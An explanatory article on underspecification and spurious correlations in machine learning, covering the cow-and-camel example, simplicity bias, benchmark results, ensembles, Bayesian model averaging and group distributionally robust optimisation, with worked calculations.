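# Training methods that keep several hypotheses open under underspecification and spurious correlation

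## What does it mean for training data to leave the explanation open?

In supervised machine learning, a developer fits a model to examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each. More than one rule usually fits a finite set of examples, and rules that give the same answers on those examples can give different answers on new ones. Ordinary training returns one of these rules. If that rule relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer, the model can pass every test its developers run and then fail in use. Several families of training methods try to keep the alternatives available. Group distributionally robust optimisation trains one model to do better on the kind of example it handles worst. Other methods train ensembles of models to disagree, average the predictions of many models weighted by each model's probability given the data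 (Bayesian averaging), or sample explanations in proportion to a score (generative flow networks).

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a small example of the problem behind all of these methods. In a training set of cow and camel photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background. Both would score 100% on the training photographs and on any number of further photographs collected in the same way. They would disagree about a cow in the desert, but the training set has no such photograph. The label of a single one would settle which classifier is right. Each classifier is a hypothesis, meaning a rule that fits the training data.

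### Risk, shift and the near-optimal set

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. Developers then test the model on held-out examples, set aside at random from the same source. A good held-out score is evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence under distribution shift, when the model is used on examples from a different distribution than the training examples.

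Lee and colleagues write the set of rules that survive such a check as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the predictors under consideration, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the risk of $f$ (its expected loss on the training distribution $p$), and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Any two members of this near-optimal set make nearly the same predictions on data from $p$. More data from $p$, held-out or otherwise, therefore gives almost no reason to pick one over the other.

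A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition and first illustrates it with a textbook model of an epidemic. In that model, early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with five. In the paper's simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the early data identically produced epidemic peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the algorithm returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

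### Partial and complete correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in training but not where the model is used. Lee and colleagues mention a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that relies on the drain will do well on those images and badly on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

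The problem depends on whether the cue is usually right in training or always right. Suppose that 5% of the cows stood on sand and 5% of the camels on grass. The background rule would then be wrong on 5% of the training distribution and the animal rule on none of it. If risk is the error rate, the background rule belongs to $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. With a partial correlation like this, the data contain evidence against the cue, and the problem is to make training use it. In the original example the correlation is complete, so both rules have zero risk and stay in the set however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The evidence then has to come from somewhere other than the training labels.

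Underspecification can look like what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, in which the spurious cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink. The intended rule then has a higher risk than the spurious one and may fall outside the near-optimal set, where a method that searches only that set will not find it.

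### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much the choice within the near-optimal set matters in real systems by retraining the same pipelines many times. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the retrained models had nearly equal held-out accuracy, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour.

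One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

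The language experiment tests spurious cues more directly. The team pretrained the language model BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The researchers correlated each model's gender gaps with the real share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models and was only weakly related to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21). So a model can do this task well without relying heavily on gender, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not know whether a given model did.

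Medical image classifiers showed a similar result on a smaller scale. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller sample of those photographs would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for skin conditions. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would readily explain, and the team describes that analysis as exploratory.

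These experiments show that models with equal scores can have learned different rules. They provide less evidence about how much of the failure in deployment comes from this source. All 50 image classifiers lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and a spread of 2.4 points is small compared with that loss. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only twice its ordinary value. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed reaches only part of the set of near-optimal models. If they are right, the trained copies may resemble one another because something steers them all to the same part of that set.

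### Simplicity bias

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that infinitely many functions can match a training set yet differ elsewhere. Inductive bias is whatever steers training towards some of these functions over others, and the agenda lists the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training data among its sources. Simplicity bias, one closely studied example, is the tendency of gradient training to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect the others.

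Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built an image task to expose simplicity bias. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit is always 0 and the photograph always shows a car. In the other the digit is always 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. The 50,000 training images contain no exceptions, so either half of the image is enough to identify the class.

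To test what a network has learned, the experimenters randomise one half of each test image at a time. They first replace the digit with one drawn at random, so that it no longer has any relation to the label, and leave the photograph alone. Then they do the reverse. All four standard architectures they trained behaved the same way. With the digits randomised, the networks' scores no longer had any relation to the true class. With the photographs randomised, the networks performed as before, and even the distribution of the raw scores behind their predictions stayed essentially the same. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although one architecture reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to work with.

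A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows that networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is less accurate, so the digit's higher accuracy (100%, against 95.4% for the photograph) need not be why they preferred it. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by it. They gave fully connected networks one simple feature, which a straight boundary could use to classify with 95% accuracy, and many complex features, each of which determined the label perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. With the simple feature added, they reached about 95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters randomised that feature. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. ERM therefore missed a rule that was strictly better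 even on the training distribution.

It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. It is harder to say that a network has wholly ignored one feature in a photograph of a cow, because the features are not separate by construction as they are in a stacked image.

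### A theorem for the XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem that gives the mechanism in a case simple enough to analyse from start to finish. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all of them $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the spurious cue. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction $\lambda$ (the minority). The remaining numbers are noise. The XOR rule is therefore always right, while the rule "copy $x_3$" is wrong with probability $\lambda$.

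The theorem concerns a two-layer network with ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers on a fresh batch of examples at every step. The proof needs small starting weights, large batches, and bounds on the learning rate and the width of the network. The assumption that matters most is that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. Under these conditions, and with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, the trained network satisfies

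$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. Without the cue, the same amount of training data would have been enough to learn XOR, up to slowly growing factors.

In the proof, the weights on the cue and those on the XOR signal both grow geometrically at first, but the cue's weights pull ahead because a constant term in their growth is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$. Once the cue's weights are large, the possible growth of the signal's weights at each step becomes exponentially small, so they stay close to their starting size. This happens because counterexamples to the cue make up too small a share of the data, not because there are too few of them. If $\lambda$ is $1/(\log d)^2$, for instance, the theorem requires batches so large that each still contains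 more than $d$ of these minority examples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full theorem for constant $\lambda$. In that case, the weights on the cue grow past a balance point and begin to shrink, which lets the signal grow. In their simulations with $d = 100$ and their idealised analysis of a single neuron, the XOR signal eventually overtakes the cue. The simulated network never discards the cue, and some neurons go on carrying $x_3$ while others carry the signal. The theorem seems to be about nearly complete correlations and limited training, and it does not prove that SGD must fail on a dataset with 5% exceptions.

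### The benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually test these methods on datasets with about that share of exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used three such datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and later work has adopted them as benchmarks. In each dataset, a group is the set of examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious cue.

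Waterbirds consists of birds cut from one photograph collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair color (blond or dark), the cue is gender, and blond men are rare. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so a model can predict the label "contradiction" from a negation word without using the first sentence.

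| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM test accuracy: average | ERM test accuracy: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 (bird type × background) | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 4 (hair colour × gender) | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 6 (relation × negation word) | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

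Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is useful because average accuracy can hide poor performance on that group. A classifier that looked only at the background would score 95% on birds drawn in the same group proportions as the training data, but 0% on waterbirds over land. The ERM networks in the table do better than that, but their worst-group accuracy on CelebA is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

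All three correlations are partial, and the networks also fit the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues report training accuracy of at least 99.9% on even the worst group of each dataset, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Yet the network misclassified four in ten new waterbirds on land. A plausible explanation is that it combined a mostly background-based rule with memorised exceptions. That combination fits the training set perfectly, so it is another hypothesis that the training labels do not rule out.

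### Three things to keep open

Methods try to keep hypotheses open in different ways, and the most literal is to keep a set of models. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should cover $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ as widely as it can, because the training data give no grounds for preferring one member. In practice, the learner keeps a handful of networks, or one network with several outputs, and these have to include the right rule. For the cows and camels, the set would contain an animal classifier and a background classifier, and someone would still have to find out which to use.

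A probability distribution over explanations is more informative, since it records how much support each has. In Bayesian methods, the posterior is this distribution after updating on the data. When the correlation is complete, the data don't change the prior odds between the two classifiers. If those odds are even, the averaged prediction for a cow in the desert is 50% cow and 50% camel, which can serve as a warning but doesn't identify the animal.

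The remaining option is to stay uncertain about where the model will be used. Sagawa and colleagues treat every mixture of the training groups as a possible test distribution and look for the single model with the lowest loss on the worst of them. The mixtures differ only in the proportions of the groups, so a mixture can contain far more waterbirds on land than the training set did, but it cannot contain cows on sand if the training set had none.

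## Do ordinary ensembles and Bayesian averaging keep the alternatives?

A common way to get several models is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Averaging their predictions gives a deep ensemble. Every member learns from the same examples and minimises the same loss, which doesn't reward members for relying on different cues. If simplicity bias leads every run to rely on the background of a photograph, all ten networks in an ensemble of ten will classify by background and make the same prediction for a cow in the desert. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "shortcut learning" for this reliance on an easy cue instead of a reliable one.

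### When the members share a shortcut

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, built two datasets that show when averaging helps. Each image contains a handwritten digit, which determines the label, and 32 coloured patches. In SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches share one colour, which always matches the digit in training. In MultiColorMNIST, each patch has its own colour code, and all 32 codes always match the digit in training. In the test images, each cue takes a random colour from the ten available with probability $p$.

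At $p = 0.8$, a single network scored 27.9% on SingleColorMNIST and an ensemble of 16 scored 27.8%. A classifier that used only the colour would score 28%, because the colour is correct in 20% of images and correct by chance in a tenth of the rest. The networks had apparently all learned the colour and ignored the digit, so averaging them could not help.

On MultiColorMNIST the same comparison gave 49.3% for one network and 64.9% for 16. Lin and colleagues blacked out patches to see which ones each network relied on, and found that different networks used different subsets. The ensemble's gain does not require any member to have learned to recognise the digit itself. At $p = 0.8$, about nine of the 32 patches show the right digit's colour, while each wrong digit's colour appears on two or three, so a classifier that only counted colours would usually be right.

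Averaging can even correct a mistake that both members make. In an example from the same paper, the training cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, the camels are brown and stand on sand, and the dogs are black and stand on a floor. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog at 0.4 and cow at 0.6, while the second scores dog at 0.4 and camel at 0.6. The average is 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble correctly chooses dog. This works only because both models learned something about shape and they wrongly choose different classes. If cow and camel were the only classes, two models that were both wrong would give the same wrong answer, and so would their average.

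*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that rewarding members for disagreeing during training harms ensembles of large networks, because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. Making members disagree on such an example moves at least one of them away from the right answer. Disagreement does less harm on inputs that the training labels leave undecided, which is where Lee and colleagues seek it.

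### Weighting hypotheses by their posterior

An ordinary ensemble gives each member an equal say. Bayesian model averaging weights each hypothesis by its posterior instead. Let $w$ be a hypothesis (for a neural network, one setting of all its weights), $p(w)$ its prior probability, and $D$ the training data. Then

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}, \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

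The left-hand formula gives the posterior, and the right-hand one averages the predictions of all the hypotheses.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the cows and camels. The background rule has a prior of 0.7, perhaps because it is simpler, and the animal rule has a prior of 0.3. Both allow for 5% label noise, so a label matches the rule's prediction with probability 0.95. Both rules predict "cow" for a cow on grass, so the label "cow" multiplies both probabilities by 0.95. A thousand such photographs multiply both by $0.95^{1000}$, and the odds remain 7 to 3.

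One photograph of a cow on sand changes this. The animal rule gives its label a probability of 0.95 and the background rule gives it only 0.05, so the posterior of the background rule is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.035}{0.320} \approx 0.11.$$

The animal rule now has about 0.89. A second cow on sand would take the background rule below 0.01.

With these weights, the average gives a cow in the desert a 32% chance of being a cow before any counterexample and an 85% chance after one. The 32% prediction is still wrong, but it is much less confident than the background rule's 5%. Averaging therefore keeps the alternative under complete correlation, but only with the weight the prior gave it.

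The calculation also depends on which hypotheses it includes. A rule such as "go by the background, except in this one photograph" would fit the counterexample as well as the animal rule does. The memorised waterbirds in the benchmark of Sagawa and colleagues suggest that networks can learn rules of roughly this kind. If such rules are included, the animal rule's advantage in posterior probability depends on how little prior probability they get.

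### Bayesian networks on shifted data

A real network has too many possible weight settings for anyone to compute the average exactly. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. For each Bayesian network, they ran the sampler for 100 iterations, discarded the first 10 and averaged the rest. Even with small networks, this took hours on eight specialised processors.

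They compared the result with two baselines. The first was maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which finds the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. In practice, this means ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The second was a deep ensemble of ten MAP networks.

An earlier study led by Izmailov had produced the result that they wanted to explain. On the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a Bayesian ResNet-20 beat the MAP network by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it scored 44%, against 69% for MAP. The new experiments, with smaller networks, found the same pattern more widely:

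- On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks beat both baselines on ordinary test images but lost even to a single MAP network on most kinds of corruption, with the largest losses under added noise.
- On MNIST digits with artificial fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%.
- When convolutional networks trained on MNIST had to read photographed house numbers, the Bayesian versions trailed both baselines by nearly 20 points.

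The Bayesian networks were most competitive when the experimenters rotated, shifted or rescaled the digits. Their weaker results elsewhere must therefore come from something that noise disturbs but rotation mostly leaves intact.

### Weights that the data never constrain

In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. Each first-layer neuron in a fully connected network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$. If pixel $i$ is always zero in training, $w_i$ has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior also treats $w_i$ as independent of the other weights, its posterior is identical to its prior. The Bayesian average therefore includes networks with values of $w_i$ drawn at random from the prior. If noise lights up the corner at test time, those random weights pass the noise on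 to the rest of the network. MAP training instead sets $w_i$ to its most probable value under the prior, normally zero, and so ignores the pixel.

Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version that covers any combination of inputs that is constant in training, such as two pixels whose values always have the same sum. For convolutional networks, the result applies to the small image patches that the first layer processes. They also tested it by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. MAP was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. A deep ensemble gets the same protection as MAP because its members are MAP solutions.

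As in the cow-and-camel example, the data leave some hypotheses at their prior odds, but the alternatives here are much worse. That example included a sensible rule based on the animal, while a standard prior over network weights includes a vast number of arbitrary responses to pixels that never varied.

The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov. Under this prior, the weights follow a normal distribution with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, which keeps those weights close to zero. EmpCov made the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 competitive with deep ensembles. It improved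 the convolutional network on MNIST only slightly, and on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP.

### A Bayesian test with a complete spurious cue

An appendix to the same paper tests a spurious cue, which corrupted pixels are not. In the Shift-MNIST training set, ten pixels reveal the label of every image, but the test images lack this signal.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
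|---|---|---|
| One MAP network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian average, standard prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian average, EmpCov prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

With the standard prior, Bayesian averaging beat the single network in both cases but fell well behind the convolutional ensemble. EmpCov did not help. Izmailov and colleagues explain that the cue pixels vary a great deal across the training images, so a prior based on input variation allows them large weights. EmpCov suppresses inputs that never changed in training, but a spurious cue changes with the label.

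On Shift-MNIST, the convolutional ensemble gained 24 points over a single network although there was only one cue, which seems to conflict with the SingleColorMNIST result. The difference may lie in the test images. In SingleColorMNIST at $p = 0.8$, the colour indicates a wrong digit 72% of the time and can override whatever a network has learned about shape. In Shift-MNIST the cue is absent, so a network can still use what it has partly learned about the digits, and this may vary between networks. The Shift-MNIST figures have no error bars, and the paper leaves a deeper analysis of spurious correlations to future work.

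### Sampling the Rashomon set

Another approach is to search the set of near-optimal models directly, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) defines this set as the models whose expected loss exceeds that of an existing reference model by at most $\epsilon$. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all candidate models that belong to the set.

Their method works on tables of data. It trains many decision trees, each on a random subset of the columns, and keeps those that perform about as well as the reference. For each tree, it computes how much every column contributes to the predictions, then groups trees with similar contributions. An ensemble of one representative tree from each group should contain trees that use the columns differently.

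For any given cue, leaving out columns at random forces some trees to predict without it, whereas retraining from new seeds does not. But this method can require many models. With 100 columns and up to ten per tree, it takes about 60,000 random trees for a 95% chance that at least one contains a particular set of four columns. The method also requires the cue to have its own columns, which the background of a photograph does not.

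Zuin and Veloso sampled 100,000 trees for each of nine public datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On truck component failures, the ensemble reached 0.911, against 0.888 for the best competitor. On two datasets where less than 0.5% of the sampled trees qualified, it did much worse than the best competitor (0.746 against 0.852, and 0.632 against 0.801). The robustness tests added random noise or shuffled feature values, and the ensemble performed best in most cases. Neither test included a cue that predicts the label in training but misleads afterwards.

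An industrial case in the same paper is closer to the problem of choosing a hypothesis. The researchers sampled about a million models that predicted surface defects in stainless steel, and 6% of them beat a model that used every feature. Metallurgists then examined representatives of the different groups. Some models implied raising the carbon content so far that the product would no longer count as duplex steel, and the metallurgists could discard these without retraining. The steelmaker turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules, and one type of defect reportedly fell from 49% to 3%. That figure does not show how much of the improvement came from having several models to choose from.

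### Perturbing one trained network

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, avoids repeated training altogether. The method takes one finished network and makes a random change to the weights of a hidden layer, which changes that layer's output from $h(x)$ to $\tilde h(x)$. It then refits the next layer, originally $W_0$ and $b_0$, on a set $S$ of training inputs:

$$\min_{W,b} \sum_{x \in S} \big\| W\tilde h(x) + b - (W_0 h(x) + b_0) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2 + \lambda \|b - b_0\|^2.$$

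The first term makes the altered network reproduce the original's behaviour on the training inputs, and the terms in $\lambda$ keep the repair small. Different random changes produce ensemble members that nearly agree on familiar data but can disagree on inputs where the repair does not generalize.

The experiments test whether this disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, the altered networks separated ordinary test images from those of two similar datasets with an AUROC of 91.6%, against 91.1% for a deep ensemble of five networks. The deep ensemble was more accurate on CIFAR-10 itself, at 96.6% against 95.6%. The main advantage of the altered networks is that they take much less time to produce. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds and building 50 members added at most about 100, while training 50 separate networks would have taken roughly 400,000. On the larger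 ImageNet collection, Quint's method did worse than a simpler detector that measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

None of these experiments tests a spurious cue, and the paper's theory suggests that the members might all rely on the same one. The members disagree only when the effect of the random change on a new input cannot be predicted from its effect on the training inputs. If the original network has learned the background and discarded the animal, its hidden layers would represent a cow on sand much like the camels on sand in the training set. The repair would then carry over to the cow, and all the members would probably call it a camel.

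## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work?

The members of an ensemble can all learn the same shortcut if they all minimise the same average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses a different loss. It trains a single model to minimise the average loss on whichever group of examples has the highest average loss.

### From a worst case to a worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet in use, called the uncertainty set. Training then minimises the highest expected loss over that set:

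$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} L_Q(\theta),$$

where $L_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on examples from $Q$.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe distributionally robust learning as a game. An adversary shifts the test distribution within a set of allowed distributions to maximise the loss, and the learner minimises the resulting loss.

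A natural choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all reweightings of the training distribution that stay within some distance of it. Hu and colleagues proved that this achieves little in classification. Suppose the background rule is wrong on 5% of photographs, all of them exceptions such as cows on sand, while the animal rule is wrong on 6%, spread evenly over every kind of photograph. An adversary who can reweight individual photographs will shift probability onto those the classifier gets wrong, and the resulting error rate depends only on the original one. Unless the adversary can push the error to 100%, the robust objective therefore ranks classifiers by their error on the training distribution, and the background rule still ranks higher. Hu and colleagues propose giving the possible shifts some structure to fix this.

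In group DRO the structure comes from the groups. The training distribution is a mixture of $m$ group distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and the adversary may change the share of each group but not the examples inside it:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

The adversary can now make the whole test set consist of cows on sand. The background rule misclassifies all of them, while the animal rule still misclassifies only 6%.

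This definition does not depend on each group's share of the training data, which makes sense when the shares are an accident of how the data were collected. In medical records, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out, they can reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests, and clinical practice changes.

Searching over every possible mixture sounds expensive, but the worst one is always a single group. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. The loss on a mixture is then $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and the adversary reaches the largest term by putting all the weight on that group. Hence

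$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} L_Q(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

A model with a loss of 0.3 on its worst group therefore has a loss of at most 0.3 on every mixture. The argument requires the criterion to be linear in the mixture. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that it fails, for example, for a ratio of two expectations.

### A worked example

We can divide the cow and camel photographs into a majority with the usual backgrounds (95% of the data) and a minority with the backgrounds swapped. Strictly, there are four groups, but using two keeps the arithmetic short. If backgrounds are easier to recognise than animals, the background rule has the lower loss on the majority.

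| Rule | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average (ERM) | Worst group (group DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 2.0 |
| Animal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The background rule's average loss is $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 2.0 = 0.195$, which is lower than the animal rule's 0.3, so ERM picks the background rule. Group DRO compares the worst-group losses, 2.0 and 0.3, and picks the animal rule. ERM would also pick the animal rule if the minority made up more than about 10.5% of the data, the share at which the two averages are equal.

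### The training algorithm

A real model's worst group can change as training goes on, and computing every group's loss over the whole dataset after each step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random, then pick an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights react.
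3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a weighted gradient step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta;(x,y))$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate.

Suppose the model currently follows the background rule, both groups have weight 0.5 and $\eta_q$ is 1. The effect is easiest to see if both weights change at once, using each group's average loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the method in this form. The new weight of the majority is

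$$q_{\text{maj}} = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.1}}{0.5\,e^{0.1} + 0.5\,e^{2.0}} \approx 0.13,$$

which leaves about 0.87 for the minority. A gradient from the minority now counts almost seven times as much as one from the majority. A second update at the same losses would take the minority's weight to 0.98. If the model then switched to the animal rule, both losses would be 0.3, both weights would grow by the same factor, and renormalising would put them back where they were. Weight returns to the majority only if its loss rises above the minority's.

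The group weights change less evenly in the version that samples one group at a time. If the first draw came from the majority, the majority's weight would rise slightly, to 0.52, whereas a first draw from the minority would raise the minority's weight to 0.88.

It would be simpler to find the worst group at each step and train only on that, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces the method with this sketch. An earlier algorithm did pick the worst group outright at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual update takes less than 5% more or less time than ordinary training. It also comes with a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss, at the average of the parameters over $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest achievable value. Then

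$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(R^2G^2 + B^2\log m)},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses. Four times as many steps halve the bound. Doubling the number of groups costs slightly more than a fourfold increase in steps. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) treats the model and the group weights as two online learners and derives better rates from the performance of each. The guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues assumes a loss that is convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks, so for those the case rests on experiments.

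### What happens when the training loss reaches zero

In the worked example, each rule had some loss on every group, so the learner had to accept a higher loss on one group to lower it on the other. A large network can avoid this trade-off by memorising the exceptions. Once its loss on every training example is close to zero, its average loss and worst-group loss are too, so it nearly minimises both objectives.

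If the average training loss is low enough, the worst group's loss must be low too. When the smallest group makes up a share $p_{\min}$ of the training data, the worst group's training loss is at most the average divided by $p_{\min}$. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so if the average training loss is 0.0001, the worst group's loss is below 0.009. Group DRO then has almost nothing left to improve, whether the network has learned to recognise birds or has memorised the 56 photographs.

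Sagawa and colleagues observed this in their 2019 experiments. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds and BERT on MultiNLI, using the usual settings, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Group DRO had the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA, 41.1%, and was less than a percentage point better on MultiNLI. They describe the results as no improvement across the board, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. The group weights may have influenced which of the near-perfect fits training reached.

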